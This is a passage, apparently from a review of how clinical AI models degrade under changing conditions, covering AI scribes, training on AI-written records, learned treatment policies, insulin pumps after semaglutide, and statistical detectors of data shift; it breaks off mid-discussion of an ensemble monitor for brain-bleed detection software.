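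*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how software drafts clinical notes. A microphone records the visit, speech recognition transcribes it, a language model turns the transcript into a draft, and the clinician edits and signs it. An error at one step can carry through to the next. If the software confuses the speakers, for example, a doctor's question can become a symptom the patient never reported. In a simulated test of five products, about three-quarters of the errors were omissions, which are hard for a clinician to spot. Kuhn also cites a study in which unedited drafts were longer than manually written summaries and had a less varied vocabulary. If a model was trained on older notes, its inputs would therefore shift even if every draft were correct.

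Clinicians correct some AI-drafted notes, including the kinds of facts that prediction models depend on. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edits, 40.0% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses (an edit could count in several categories). The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it cannot show how often drafts need correction. The study also did not examine which errors remained or how the same clinicians wrote before they had an AI scribe.

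Fewer studies have measured coding, although sellers have begun to promote scribes as a source of revenue. *Policy brief*, a commentary on scribes and billing, quotes one company's claim that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". *Large Language Models in Surgery*, a review, cites a study in which combined AI and human scribes raised financial productivity by 12.1% within 50 days. More visits, fuller notes or higher-paying codes could each produce such a gain. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared doctors with and without scribes at one health system, measuring billing units, visits and claim denials separately. These measures do not show which diagnoses entered the record.

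There is good evidence from real hospitals that AI now drafts many notes. But Togunwa and Platt (2026) say in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* that few studies examine how scribes affect prediction models or other uses of the data.

### AI-written text as input to other models

Experiments offer a more direct, though artificial, test. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models existed. Seven language models then read each record and wrote the discharge summary's account of the hospital stay. For comparison, the researchers inserted copied human text or boilerplate of the same length in the same places.

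When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven models wrote accounts less similar to the clinician's own than when copied text took up the same space. Similarity fell by 0.66 to 1.13 points on a 100-point scale of word overlap. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest, at about half the variation between repeated runs of one model. The summaries' content caused the drop, because having an AI reword the copied notes without changing their content made almost no difference. With AI summaries in the record, the main model tested wrote longer accounts with more claims absent from the clinician's version, but hardly any more that contradicted it.

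In a second experiment, the researchers had an AI reword a passage in each record and add an unsupported diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, phrased as a possibility. The main model mentioned the added diagnosis in its own account in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. Across five other models, these rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% and from 2.5% to 23.9%, respectively. When the models mentioned the diagnosis, they almost always presented it as a possibility. Overall quality scores hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

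The prompts instructed the models to preserve any uncertainty in the notes, so a model that repeated a "possible" diagnosis was partly following instructions, and the original error was in the inserted text. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the insertions judged only 14 to be unsupported by the record. The insertions also used the formal titles of diagnosis codes, which doctors seldom write. When a different AI wrote shorter insertions, the main model's rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%. The study shows that an unsupported diagnosis can spread from one note to the next, but because it used synthetic insertions into old records, it cannot show how often this happens in hospitals that use scribes.

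AI-written notes can do further damage if developers use them as training data. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real medical text, had them write new text, and trained the next generation only on that output. For radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 distinct words to about 200 by the fourth generation, and words such as "mass", "nodule" and "fracture" disappeared from the sample. Each generation started from the same original model, so the decline came from the data.

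In another test, each generation of models learned to write reports on real chest X-rays from the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" when a serious abnormality was present rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The paper also reports that, by the fourth generation, the models called 95.2% of the images normal and found a collapsed lung in 95.2%. These two figures can both be right only if the second count includes sentences that rule out a collapsed lung.

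Including real reports in each round of training slowed the decline, but a small share did not prevent it. In a smaller experiment, training on AI text alone reduced the vocabulary from 3,611 words to 62. When a quarter of the reports were real, the vocabulary fell to 43 words with random mixing and to 93 when the researchers also filtered out poor AI text. Larger shares of real data worked better. This closed loop is much harsher than hospital practice, where clinicians edit drafts and new facts about patients keep arriving, so its error rates do not predict what will happen in a hospital. The results are still a reason to keep AI text separate in training data.

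### Checks on the data

Laboratories can catch many measurement changes before they affect a model by testing the same blood samples with the old and new kits. After the switch, the monitoring team should plot new results by test date, separately for each laboratory and device. If one of ten laboratories starts reporting glucose in mmol/L instead of mg/dL, the overall median will hardly move, but that laboratory's median will fall to about an eighteenth of its old value. The software should store the unit with every result and hold back any result whose unit it does not recognise.

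To find out why values are missing, the team can compare, for each test, how many orders doctors place each day, how many results the laboratory issues and how many results reach the model. A fall in orders is a change in practice, while a gap between the results issued and those that reach the model is a technical fault. The team should also track the age of the results the model uses. To test for BEACON's fault, it can make the last lactate result in real cases look older, change nothing else, and see whether the predicted risk drops.

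Before a change of codes or software, a clinician should review every code that has no match or several matches in the new system, starting with those that most affect the model's predictions. During the changeover, the team can run the same patients' records through both systems and compare each model input. Afterwards, the team can count each diagnosis monthly to find any that jumped when the system changed.

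Labels need a check that does not depend on billing. Each year, reviewers can apply one fixed definition of sepsis to a random sample of charts with the code and another without it. After weighting the two samples by how common each group is, the team can estimate s and f and calculate

true share with sepsis = (coded share − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the invented hospital after the payment change, this gives (0.090 − 0.044) ÷ (0.960 − 0.044), or 5%, the same as before the change. The team would then know to correct the labels and leave the model's predicted risks unchanged.

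The record should show whether a clinician typed each passage of a note, copied it or accepted it from an AI draft, and which version of the tool produced any AI draft. Togunwa and Platt also call for labels on AI-written text, and for hospitals' quality systems to include data about scribes. With those labels, a team can compare a model's predictions for clinicians' patients before and after those clinicians adopt a scribe, using clinicians without one as a control. It can also rerun the model with the AI-written passages removed. If a patient's predicted risk changes substantially, someone should check whether the removed text contained a real finding or a diagnosis that no clinician had made.

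## Learned treatment policies and insulin controllers under changed conditions

A prediction model estimates a risk and leaves the decision to a clinician, but some software also chooses the treatment. A learned policy is a rule, learned from data or in a simulator, that maps a patient's state to a treatment, such as a volume of fluid for a patient with sepsis. A controller repeatedly measures a patient and adjusts treatment, as an automated insulin pump does every few minutes. A new drug can make a prediction model outdated. It can also make a policy or controller choose the wrong dose, and the next decision then starts from the patient's response to that dose.

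### State, action, transition and reward

Researchers usually build learned policies with reinforcement learning, a method for finding the series of decisions that gives the best long-term result. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, apply it to intensive-care records. Their set-up has four main parts:

- The state, s, is the patient's condition. Software infers it from 38 items, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age, and from the patient's earlier course.
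- The action, a, is one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), with five dose levels for each.
- The transition, P(s′ | s, a), is the probability that a patient in state s who gets action a will be in state s′ at the next decision.
- The reward is 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. In other tasks, each step can earn a reward.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the total reward over a patient's course, often with later rewards discounted slightly.

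A change in the transition is the counterpart of concept shift. Patients in the same state who get the same treatment now respond differently.

### Errors that build on each other

A policy's error changes the inputs it receives next, whereas a prediction model's overestimate of a patient's risk does not by itself do so. Suppose a patient has become more sensitive to insulin and a policy gives the old dose. The patient's glucose drops to a level that was rare in the training data, so the policy's next choice is less reliable, and a second error can push the glucose further from the values common in that data. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) therefore describes generalisation as harder for policies than for predictions, since a policy has to work in the states that its own actions create.

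A policy that makes decisions more often has more chances to reach an unfamiliar state. If each decision had a 1% chance of leading to one, setting a single two-hour infusion would carry a 1% risk, while making twelve ten-minute decisions would carry a risk of about 11%. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, suspect that this is why some of their simulated insulin policies did worse than expected when making frequent decisions.

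Past data also contain little information about treatments clinicians rarely chose. In an invented example, 10,000 past patients were in the same state, and only 20 got a high dose. Sixteen of the 20 (80%) survived, compared with 70% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for survival on the high dose runs from about 56% to 94%, so the high dose may be much worse than the usual treatment. A training method that selects the dose with the highest observed survival will still favour it. The doctors may also have picked those 20 patients for a reason nobody recorded.

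Sun and Tang limit this danger by excluding actions that clinicians were very unlikely to take in a given state. But the method also excludes better treatments when they first arrive, because they are rare or absent in the records.

### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Trying an untested policy on patients could harm them, so researchers first estimate how it would have performed using records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. This is off-policy evaluation. One common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. Patient i gets the weight

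wᵢ = Π [ π(aₖ | sₖ) ÷ π_b(aₖ | sₖ) ], multiplied over all decisions k

where π is the new policy and π_b is the clinicians' estimated pattern of choices. If Gᵢ is the patient's return, the estimated value of the policy is

Σ wᵢGᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

The weights can leave very little usable data. Suppose each patient needs ten decisions, and at each one the policy makes a choice that clinicians made half the time. Only one patient in 1,024 will have had the policy's treatment at every step, so about ten of 10,000 records are usable. Sun and Tang report this problem using the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ², which is also about ten here.

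A large effective sample size does not make the estimate valid after practice changes. The probability of a patient's whole course is

P(s₀) · Π π(aₖ | sₖ) · P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ)

The weights adjust for the difference between the clinicians' treatment choices and the policy's. They leave out the probabilities of starting states and transitions, which cancel when they are the same in the old records and the new setting. If patients now respond differently to treatment, the transition probabilities no longer cancel, and the old records don't contain the data needed to correct for the change.

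In an invented example, 70% of sepsis patients in the old records survived after a large volume of fluid and 60% after a small volume, and the two groups were otherwise alike. The hospital then introduces another drug that raises survival with the small volume to 75% and leaves it at 70% with the large one. Off-policy evaluation on the old records still puts the large volume 10 points ahead, although it is now 5 points behind. Adding more old records would narrow the confidence interval around this estimate without correcting the error.

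Researchers can reduce some errors by comparing several methods of off-policy evaluation, but Zhao warns that the methods share assumptions, so their agreement doesn't prove the estimates are right. For example, none can fully adjust for an unrecorded reason for treatment.

Frost and colleagues showed how wrong the estimates can be, even without a new drug. Researchers often group irregular hospital records into equal time intervals before training. In real intensive-care data, this grouping reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of the glucose measurements and insulin changes that fell in the same interval. The glucose reading that had prompted a dose therefore looked like a result of that dose. Frost and colleagues then trained insulin policies on data from 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes and ran the policies in the simulator that had produced the data.

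With four-hour intervals, every policy did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. Off-policy evaluation on the grouped data nevertheless predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, while its predictions on the original, irregular data were reasonably accurate. Decision times in the simulator were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the error may be larger or smaller in a hospital. The experiment is still strong evidence that a policy can pass a test on processed records and fail in the setting those records came from.

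Few learned treatment policies have been tested on anything other than past records. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied only on past records, two used a simulator and three included a prospective trial in people.

### A prostate cancer policy in a simulator

A simulator lets researchers deliberately change the disease and observe the effects. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) does this for abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment kills the cancer cells that are sensitive to the drug and leaves resistant cells to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug so that some sensitive cells survive and hold back the resistant ones.

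The existing rule uses prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of tumour size. Doctors stop the drug when PSA falls below half its starting value and restart it when PSA returns to the starting value. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, the median time to progression was more than twice as long as in patients who got continuous treatment at around the same time, but the trial was not randomised.

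In the simulator, S sensitive and R resistant cells change over time as follows:

dS/dt = r₁S · [1 − (S + R) ÷ (κ(1 − λu))]

dR/dt = r₂R · [1 − (αS + R) ÷ κ]

Here r₁ and r₂ are growth rates, κ is the largest number of cells the body can support, and u is 1 when the patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise. The drug lowers the limit for sensitive cells by λ = 95%. Because α is 6, one sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would.

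The state is the two cell counts. The action is to give or withhold the drug for the next 28 days, and each month without progression earns a reward of 1. The policy does not receive the cell counts, so it bases each action on past PSA readings and treatments. The researchers trained it on about a million simulated patients and tested it on 1,000 others for up to 65 months.

Mean progression-free time was 50.35 months with the learned policy, 29.58 with the existing rule and 15.81 with continuous treatment. The learned policy used about as much drug as the existing rule (treatment in 30% of months compared with 29%), but in shorter, more frequent courses.

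This advantage depends heavily on the definition of progression. Xie and colleagues counted a tumour as having progressed once it was 20% larger than at the start, even if the patient was on a break from the drug. When they counted only growth during treatment, the learned policy's advantage over the existing rule shrank from 21 months to about one (53.79 months against 52.60), and the policy did no better than withholding the drug whenever the safety rules allowed. They reject the second definition because it ignores growth during breaks, which is a reasonable objection.

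Errors in PSA readings also made both the learned policy and the existing rule perform much worse. The researchers multiplied each reading by a random factor between about 0.82 and 1.22, which is close to the test's normal variation. The learned policy's result fell from 50.35 to 32.96 months, and the existing rule's fell from 29.58 to 16.46. If a tumour has grown to 120% of its starting size and the reading is 18% too low, PSA appears to be at 98% of its starting value. The existing rule then continues the break even though the disease has already progressed. A policy trained with such errors achieved 44.49 months when tested with them and 45.94 without them.

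### Training for the worst case

Xie and colleagues also trained policies for changes in the disease itself. They created 32 versions of it by varying α and the growth rates around their fitted values, and set up training as a game:

max over π of [ min over σ of J(π, σ) ]

J is the mean progression-free time and π is the treatment policy. The opponent, σ, chooses how the disease behaves each month to minimize J. The policy is trained to maximize J against the most harmful opponent.

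For example, suppose policy A gives 60, 50 and 15 months under three versions of a disease, and policy B gives 45, 40 and 30. Policy A has the higher average, but worst-case training selects B because its lowest result is 30 months, compared with 15 for A.

An opponent that chose the disease's behaviour every month could make the policy too cautious. The researchers therefore let it choose in only a share ρ of months, on average, and drew the behaviour at random in the others. They trained the robust policy in this table with ρ = 0.25.

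| Disease in the test | Continuous treatment | Existing rule | Learned policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted to patients | 15.81 | 29.58 | 50.35 | 48.77 |
| Random version each month | 16.11 | 19.04 | 45.74 | 53.31 |
| Opponent chooses in 25% of months | 15.68 | 17.92 | 39.12 | 46.57 |
| Opponent chooses every month | 12.72 | 11.65 | 17.46 | 23.26 |

*Mean progression-free time in months, on simulated patients.*

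The second row is the most informative. Random variation made the disease slightly easier to control on average, since results with continuous treatment improved. The ordinary learned policy still lost almost five months, so it must have relied on the exact values it was trained on. The robust policy gave up less than two months under the original conditions and gained more than seven when the disease varied.

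Its advantage was smaller under the harshest test with 32 new versions of the disease, at 19.36 months against 17.44. All of these versions used the same two equations, which a tumour that developed a new kind of resistance might not follow. Worst-case training protects only against the changes that its designers include. Zhao likewise warns that a worst case that leaves out the real change gives false reassurance.

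All these results come from simulated patients. Xie and colleagues took the equations and their fitted values from an earlier team, which had fitted them to PSA records from only 32 real patients, and used the same equations to train and test the policies. The study is good evidence that a policy can be fragile and that varied training can help within a simulator, but it does not show that the policy would delay progression in people.

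### How an insulin pump corrects itself

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a controller. The controller uses feedback, repeatedly comparing measured glucose with a target and adjusting the flow of insulin. If a person starts to need less insulin for any reason, their glucose falls and the controller reduces the flow.

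Many of these controllers use a model of the body instead of a policy learned through reinforcement learning. The Cambridge system, described in *Impact of Ultra-Rapid Insulin on Boost and Ease-Off* (Royston, Boughton and colleagues, 2024), starts with the user's weight and total daily insulin. It then adjusts its estimates of how much insulin the user needs per day, at different times of day and around meals. Users can also select Ease-off mode when they need less insulin, for instance during exercise, or Boost mode when they need more.

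Feedback works less well for meals because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. Users of most systems therefore enter the carbohydrates they are about to eat, and the pump gives a meal dose (bolus) in addition to the background (basal) insulin it delivers throughout the day. If the setting that converts carbohydrates into insulin is out of date, the pump can give too large a dose before the sensor detects a problem.

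This example is invented and is not dosing advice. A person needs 1.25 units of basal insulin an hour and 8 units for a meal with 80 grams of carbohydrate. A new drug lowers all insulin needs by 25%, so the person now needs 0.94 units an hour and 6 units for the same meal. The pump still uses the old meal setting and delivers 8 units, which is 2 too many.

The pump cannot take insulin back. It can only withhold basal insulin that the person would otherwise need, and

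2 units ÷ 0.94 units an hour ≈ 2.1 hours

The pump must therefore suspend all delivery for about 2.1 hours to offset one meal dose. If it only halves the flow, it needs more than four hours. Three such meals a day would require 6.4 hours of full suspension.

Even then, the excess meal insulin offsets the missing basal insulin only in total. Royston and colleagues cite studies in which insulin has its greatest effect 90 to 180 minutes after delivery, so the excess meal insulin can push glucose too low before the missing basal insulin has made much difference. A controller that adapts its meal doses can reduce the error at later meals, but only after it has observed the effects of some wrong doses.

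### Semaglutide in people with automated pumps

Semaglutide, a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes and obesity, causes this kind of shift. It reduces appetite and slows stomach emptying, and people with type 1 diabetes who take it usually need less insulin. Two randomised trials tested it in people with automated pumps.

The larger, ADJUST-T1D, enrolled 72 adults with type 1 diabetes and obesity for 26 weeks. The three goals were to spend more than 70% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, to spend less than 4% of the time below 70, and to lose at least 5% of body weight. *Semaglutide in Adults with Type 1 Diabetes and Obesity* (2025) reports that 36% of the semaglutide group met all three, compared with none of the placebo group. Time in the target range rose by 8.8 percentage points more with semaglutide than with placebo. Each group had two episodes of severe hypoglycaemia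 (dangerously low glucose).

In the other trial, at McGill University in Montreal, each participant took semaglutide and placebo in turn. According to Healio's *Semaglutide improves glucose control in automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes* (2024), the 24 people in the final analysis had glucose in range 74% of the time on semaglutide and 69% on placebo. Time with low glucose did not differ. The only severe hypoglycaemia occurred on placebo, but two people on semaglutide had ketosis, a build-up of acids called ketones that can occur when the body has too little insulin.

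*Effect of Semaglutide on Insulin Dose Reduction in Adults* (Karakus, Akturk and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the insulin doses in ADJUST-T1D. The table shows the change from the start of the trial in the semaglutide group.

| | Week 4 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total insulin | −18% | −23% |
| Bolus insulin | −23% | −31% |
| Basal insulin | −12% | −16% |

Most of the reduction came in the first four weeks, when participants were taking a quarter of the final semaglutide dose and had lost little weight. Karakus and colleagues estimate that weight loss explained 17% of the difference from placebo at week 4 and 48% at week 26. A clinic that waited for patients to lose weight before adjusting the pump would therefore act too late.

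The researchers advise reducing insulin by 20% to 30% when semaglutide treatment starts, but they apply this range to total insulin in one place and to bolus insulin in another. The week 4 results fit bolus insulin better, because total insulin had fallen by only 18%.

Part of the fall in bolus insulin happened because people ate less. Carbohydrate entries, available for two-thirds of participants, fell by about 22% by week 26. If someone eats 22% less carbohydrate and a clinician also cuts the insulin per gram by 30%, meal insulin falls by 45%, much more than the average fall in the trial. The clinician has to decide whether a planned cut includes the effect of smaller meals.

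Expert advice also depends on the patient's glucose before treatment. diaTribe's *Use of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), a guide for clinicians based on an expert consensus, recommends no initial insulin cut for people whose glucose is in range less than half the time and who spend little time with low glucose. For automated pump users who are in range at least 70% of the time, it suggests cutting basal insulin by 15% and bolus insulin by 25%. Notes from a meeting of T1D Exchange, a US diabetes network, suggest larger cuts of up to 30% or more for people with the lowest average glucose.

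### What the pumps did and what the staff did

The trials found benefits without an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but this does not show that the pumps handled the change alone. In ADJUST-T1D, investigators adjusted pump settings when participants started semaglutide and when its dose rose. The fall in insulin use therefore reflects both the investigators' changes and the pumps' automatic adjustments.

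The McGill trial does not separate them either. The review *Obesity in Type 1 Diabetes* describes 11 weeks of gradually increasing semaglutide or placebo, followed by four weeks on the automated system. The controller was therefore started after insulin needs had changed. The trial shows that it worked well under the new conditions but does not show how it would have performed while needs were falling.

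Karakus and colleagues note that symptomatic hypoglycaemia increased in earlier trials of liraglutide, a related drug. They attribute this partly to the lack of a good plan for reducing insulin and the absence of glucose sensors and automated pumps. These trials suggest that the combination of automation and supervision matters, but the comparison is weak because the drug and the participants also differed.

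For the same glucose results, the diaTribe guide recommends smaller basal cuts for automated pumps than for injections, but the same bolus cuts for both. The experts presumably expect a pump to lower basal insulin by itself but not mealtime doses, which matches the invented example.

Severe hypoglycaemia was also too rare for a firm conclusion. ADJUST-T1D had two episodes in each group, so if the episodes were independent, the true rate on semaglutide could be from about a fourteenth of the placebo rate to 14 times the placebo rate. ADA Meeting News' *Add-on therapy improves glycemic outcomes and weight loss in adults* reports that the trial required an HbA1c, a measure of average glucose, of 7% to 10%. This gave participants some protection from low glucose at the start. In people with lower values, a smaller dosing error could cause hypoglycaemia.

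Evidence from routine care covers more patients but is less controlled. *Effectiveness and Safety of Semaglutide in Type 1 Diabetes* compared 879 Danish users with similar people who did not take the drug. The users' rate of hospital admission for hypoglycaemia was 0.64 times that of the non-users (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.19). This is reassuring, but only 257 of the users had pumps, and doctors may have chosen patients they expected to do well.

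About half of the Danish users had stopped semaglutide within a year, which can shift insulin needs back. Montaser, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Glycaemic Changes After Semaglutide Discontinuation in Adults With Type 1 Diabetes*, followed 16 people who stopped the drug after ADJUST-T1D and 22 from the placebo group for about three months, without contact from study staff. Median time in range fell by 3.6 percentage points in those who stopped and rose by 1.5 in the placebo group, while time with low glucose hardly changed in either. After adjustment for time in range at the end of the trial, the difference was 5.0 points but could have been chance (p = 0.054). The pumps apparently did not fully make up for the loss of the drug, though the groups were small and the participants' own doctors may have changed the pump settings.

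A glucose controller can also miss a dangerous change because it measures only glucose. The two cases of ketosis in the McGill trial occurred without the high glucose that often accompanies it. So a person who eats little and gets too little insulin can have good glucose readings while their ketones rise. The diaTribe guide tells users to test for ketones when they are ill, eat less or cut insulin substantially, and never to stop insulin completely. It also recommends follow-up every four to eight weeks while the semaglutide dose is rising.

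A trial could measure what the pump and the staff each contribute. Researchers could first use a simulator to find settings that are safe to compare. They could then randomly assign people starting semaglutide to an immediate cut in meal doses or to a cut only when sensor readings show that one is needed. Both groups would use the same controller and safety limits. The pump's records would need to separate staff changes, user changes and automatic adjustments.

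## Detecting shift before outcomes are known

An insulin pump's sensor shows within hours whether a dose was too large, but hospitals usually wait much longer to find out whether a prediction was right. They must wait two weeks to check a forecast of death within two weeks, and Clalit must wait a year to check its forecasts of hospital stays. If the outcome is also rare, a team may need months of data to show that a model has got worse. Label-free detection avoids the wait by comparing the model's inputs or outputs for recent patients with those for earlier patients. The software raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Clalit noticed its new LDH kit this way.

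### Setting up a detector

A team has to make five choices before it switches on a detector. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, made them for a model that predicts death in hospital, using records from seven Toronto hospitals.

| Choice | What the team decides | Toronto's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Which patients represent normal conditions | 10,000 random patients from the original data |
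| Window | Which recent patients to compare with them | The last 14 days, moved forward daily |
| Comparison | Inputs, outputs or agreement with other models | The model's predicted risks |
| Test | How to measure the difference and allow for chance | Maximum mean discrepancy |
| Alarm threshold | How unlikely the difference must be | p below 0.05, or below 0.01 to trigger an update |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed.

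The reference period should cover at least a full year, or the detector may raise an alarm every influenza season. The team also has to decide whether to keep the reference fixed or update it. In *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, the 2023 version of the same study, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues refreshed the detector every day with the latest 25,000 patients. A moving reference works well for sudden changes but can miss slow ones. If patients' average age rises by six months a year, recent patients will never be much older than the last 25,000, but after a decade they will be five years older on average than the patients in the training data.

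A short window can reveal a change quickly, but it contains few patients. Suppose the share of patients who come from nursing homes rises from 10% to 15%. With 100 patients in the window, chance alone typically moves the share by about 3 points, so a test will often miss the rise. With 1,000 patients, chance moves it by about 1 point, so the rise is easy to detect. A longer window includes more patients but takes longer to reflect a change. One week after a sudden change, half of the patients in a 14-day window still come from before it. The Toronto researchers chose 14 days partly because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks.

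### Testing one input at a time

The simplest detectors test each input separately. For a number such as blood glucose, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over v of | F_ref(v) − F_new(v) |

F(v) is the share of patients with a value of v or less, and D is the largest gap in that share between reference and recent patients. If 40% of reference patients had a glucose of 100 mg/dL or less, only 30% of recent patients do, and the gap is no larger at any other value, then D is 0.10. With 1,000 patients in each group, chance alone produces a D above about 0.06 in only 1 in 20 tests, so this difference raises an alarm at the 0.05 level. The chi-squared test makes a similar comparison for categories, such as route of admission.

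The p-value depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the change. If average age differs by half a year and ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the p-value is about 0.6 with 1,000 patients in each group and far below 0.001 with 100,000. A busy hospital network could therefore get alarms about differences that no clinician would care about, so a team should also set a minimum size. The software library *dashi* measures size with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

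JS(P, Q) = √[ ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ], where M = ½(P + Q)

and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(v) · log₂[P(v) ÷ M(v)], summed over the possible values v

The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It is 0.06 for the invented hospital whose share of women rose from 48% to 55%. With 1,000 patients in each group, this harmless change has a p-value of about 0.002, low enough to trigger an alarm.

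### The price of false alarms

A test at the 0.05 level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. One test a day therefore gives about 18 false alarms a year. The Toronto model has 91 inputs, and testing each of them daily would give

91 × 365 × 0.05 ≈ 1,660 false alarms a year

or between four and five a day. If an analyst needed two hours to look into each one, the work would fill nearly two full-time jobs. Staff would more likely stop reading the alarms.

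The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of inputs, which lowers it to 0.00055 and brings the total back to about 18 false alarms a year. A single daily test at the 0.01 level gives about four a year. A team could also test once every 14 days on entirely new patients, which gives about one a year at the 0.05 level. However, a stricter threshold misses more real shifts, and testing less often finds them later.

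Overlapping windows cluster false alarms without changing their average number. Two successive 14-day windows share 13 days of patients, so an unusual fortnight can trigger alarms several days in a row, which a team can count as one event. But hospital data vary with weekends, holidays and the arrival of new junior doctors, and this variation will add alarms to the totals above.

### Comparing whole patients

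Tests that check one input at a time cannot detect a change in how inputs combine. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have a fever and 20% have low blood pressure, and those rates stay the same while the share of patients with both rises from 4% to 15%. Neither input's distribution has changed, but far more patients have a dangerous combination.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole patients. It needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two patients are. A common one is

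k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ 2σ²)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between two patients' inputs and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical patients score 1, and very different ones score close to 0. If x and x′ are different reference patients, and y and y′ different recent ones, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

When both groups come from the same population, the three averages differ only by chance and MMD² is about zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 among reference patients, 0.60 among recent patients and 0.55 between the two groups, MMD² is 0.10.

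To test whether chance could explain the 0.10, software can pool all the patients, split them at random into two groups 1,000 times and recalculate the value each time. If eight of the splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is about 0.008. This replaces 91 tests with one, but a low p-value does not show which input changed. With many inputs, random variation in the unimportant ones can also hide a change in the few that matter.

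A team can reduce that noise by testing the model's outputs for shift. The model condenses each patient's inputs into a predicted risk, so changes that don't affect those risks don't affect the test. But two changes can cancel out. If older patients raise the average predicted risk by 3 points and a faulty laboratory connection lowers it by 3, the distribution of risks may barely change even though many individual predictions are wrong. The outputs also shift when a hospital admits sicker patients, even if the model predicts their risks correctly.

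### Flagging unusual patients

The tests so far need a group of recent patients. A one-class support vector machine checks one patient at a time. During training it draws a boundary around the reference patients, using a kernel like the one in MMD. A new patient x counts as familiar if

Σ αᵢ · k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

where the xᵢ are reference patients, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ. A setting called ν (nu) controls roughly what share of the reference patients may fall outside the boundary.

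In *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift*, Jones and Farrow (2025) tried this on measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours. They used 569 real records and 145 synthetic ones, with 21 inputs and ν set to 1%. To simulate a shift, they took the records with the largest and smallest average nucleus, moved each 0.4 standard deviations further out, and generated new records around these two points.

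| Random scatter, as a share of the normal spread | Shifted records the method missed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27 |
| 10% | 486 |
| 30% | 851 |

More scatter puts more simulated records back among the real ones, so the rise is expected. The test was also easy, because both groups were centred beyond the most extreme real patient. Many real shifts happen inside the boundary. If malignant tumours went from 40% to 60% of a clinic's cases and each looked like tumours in the training data, the method would flag very few patients.

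A hospital needs to know how many ordinary new patients the method would flag, but Jones and Farrow do not report this. If the rate really were 1%, the method would flag about 10 of every 1,000 patients even without a shift. A team should measure the rate on patients whose records it kept out of training, then watch for a rise. One flag is a reason to treat that patient's prediction with caution, but very weak evidence that the population has changed.

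### Disagreement among several models

A hospital can also run other models on the same patient's data and count how many agree with the one in use. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, built at Stanford University for software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The check, called the Ensemble Monitoring Model, consists of five models with different designs, all trained for the same task. It needs only the monitored product's final answer, so hospitals can use it even though vendors rarely let them see inside their products.

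The researchers tried it on 2,919 scans. These are the results for a commercial product with FDA clearance:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 9% of the scans where all five models agreed with it and on 35% of those where at least one disagreed, so disagreement helps identify errors. But all five models agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, nearly a quarter. Most of these scans showed extremely faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood.

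Flagging every disagreement would send 45% of scans back for a closer look, so the researchers set stricter rules. They advised less confidence in a "bleed" result if two or fewer of the five models agreed with it, and in a "no bleed" result only if none did. They then estimated the rules' effect at three levels of prevalence.

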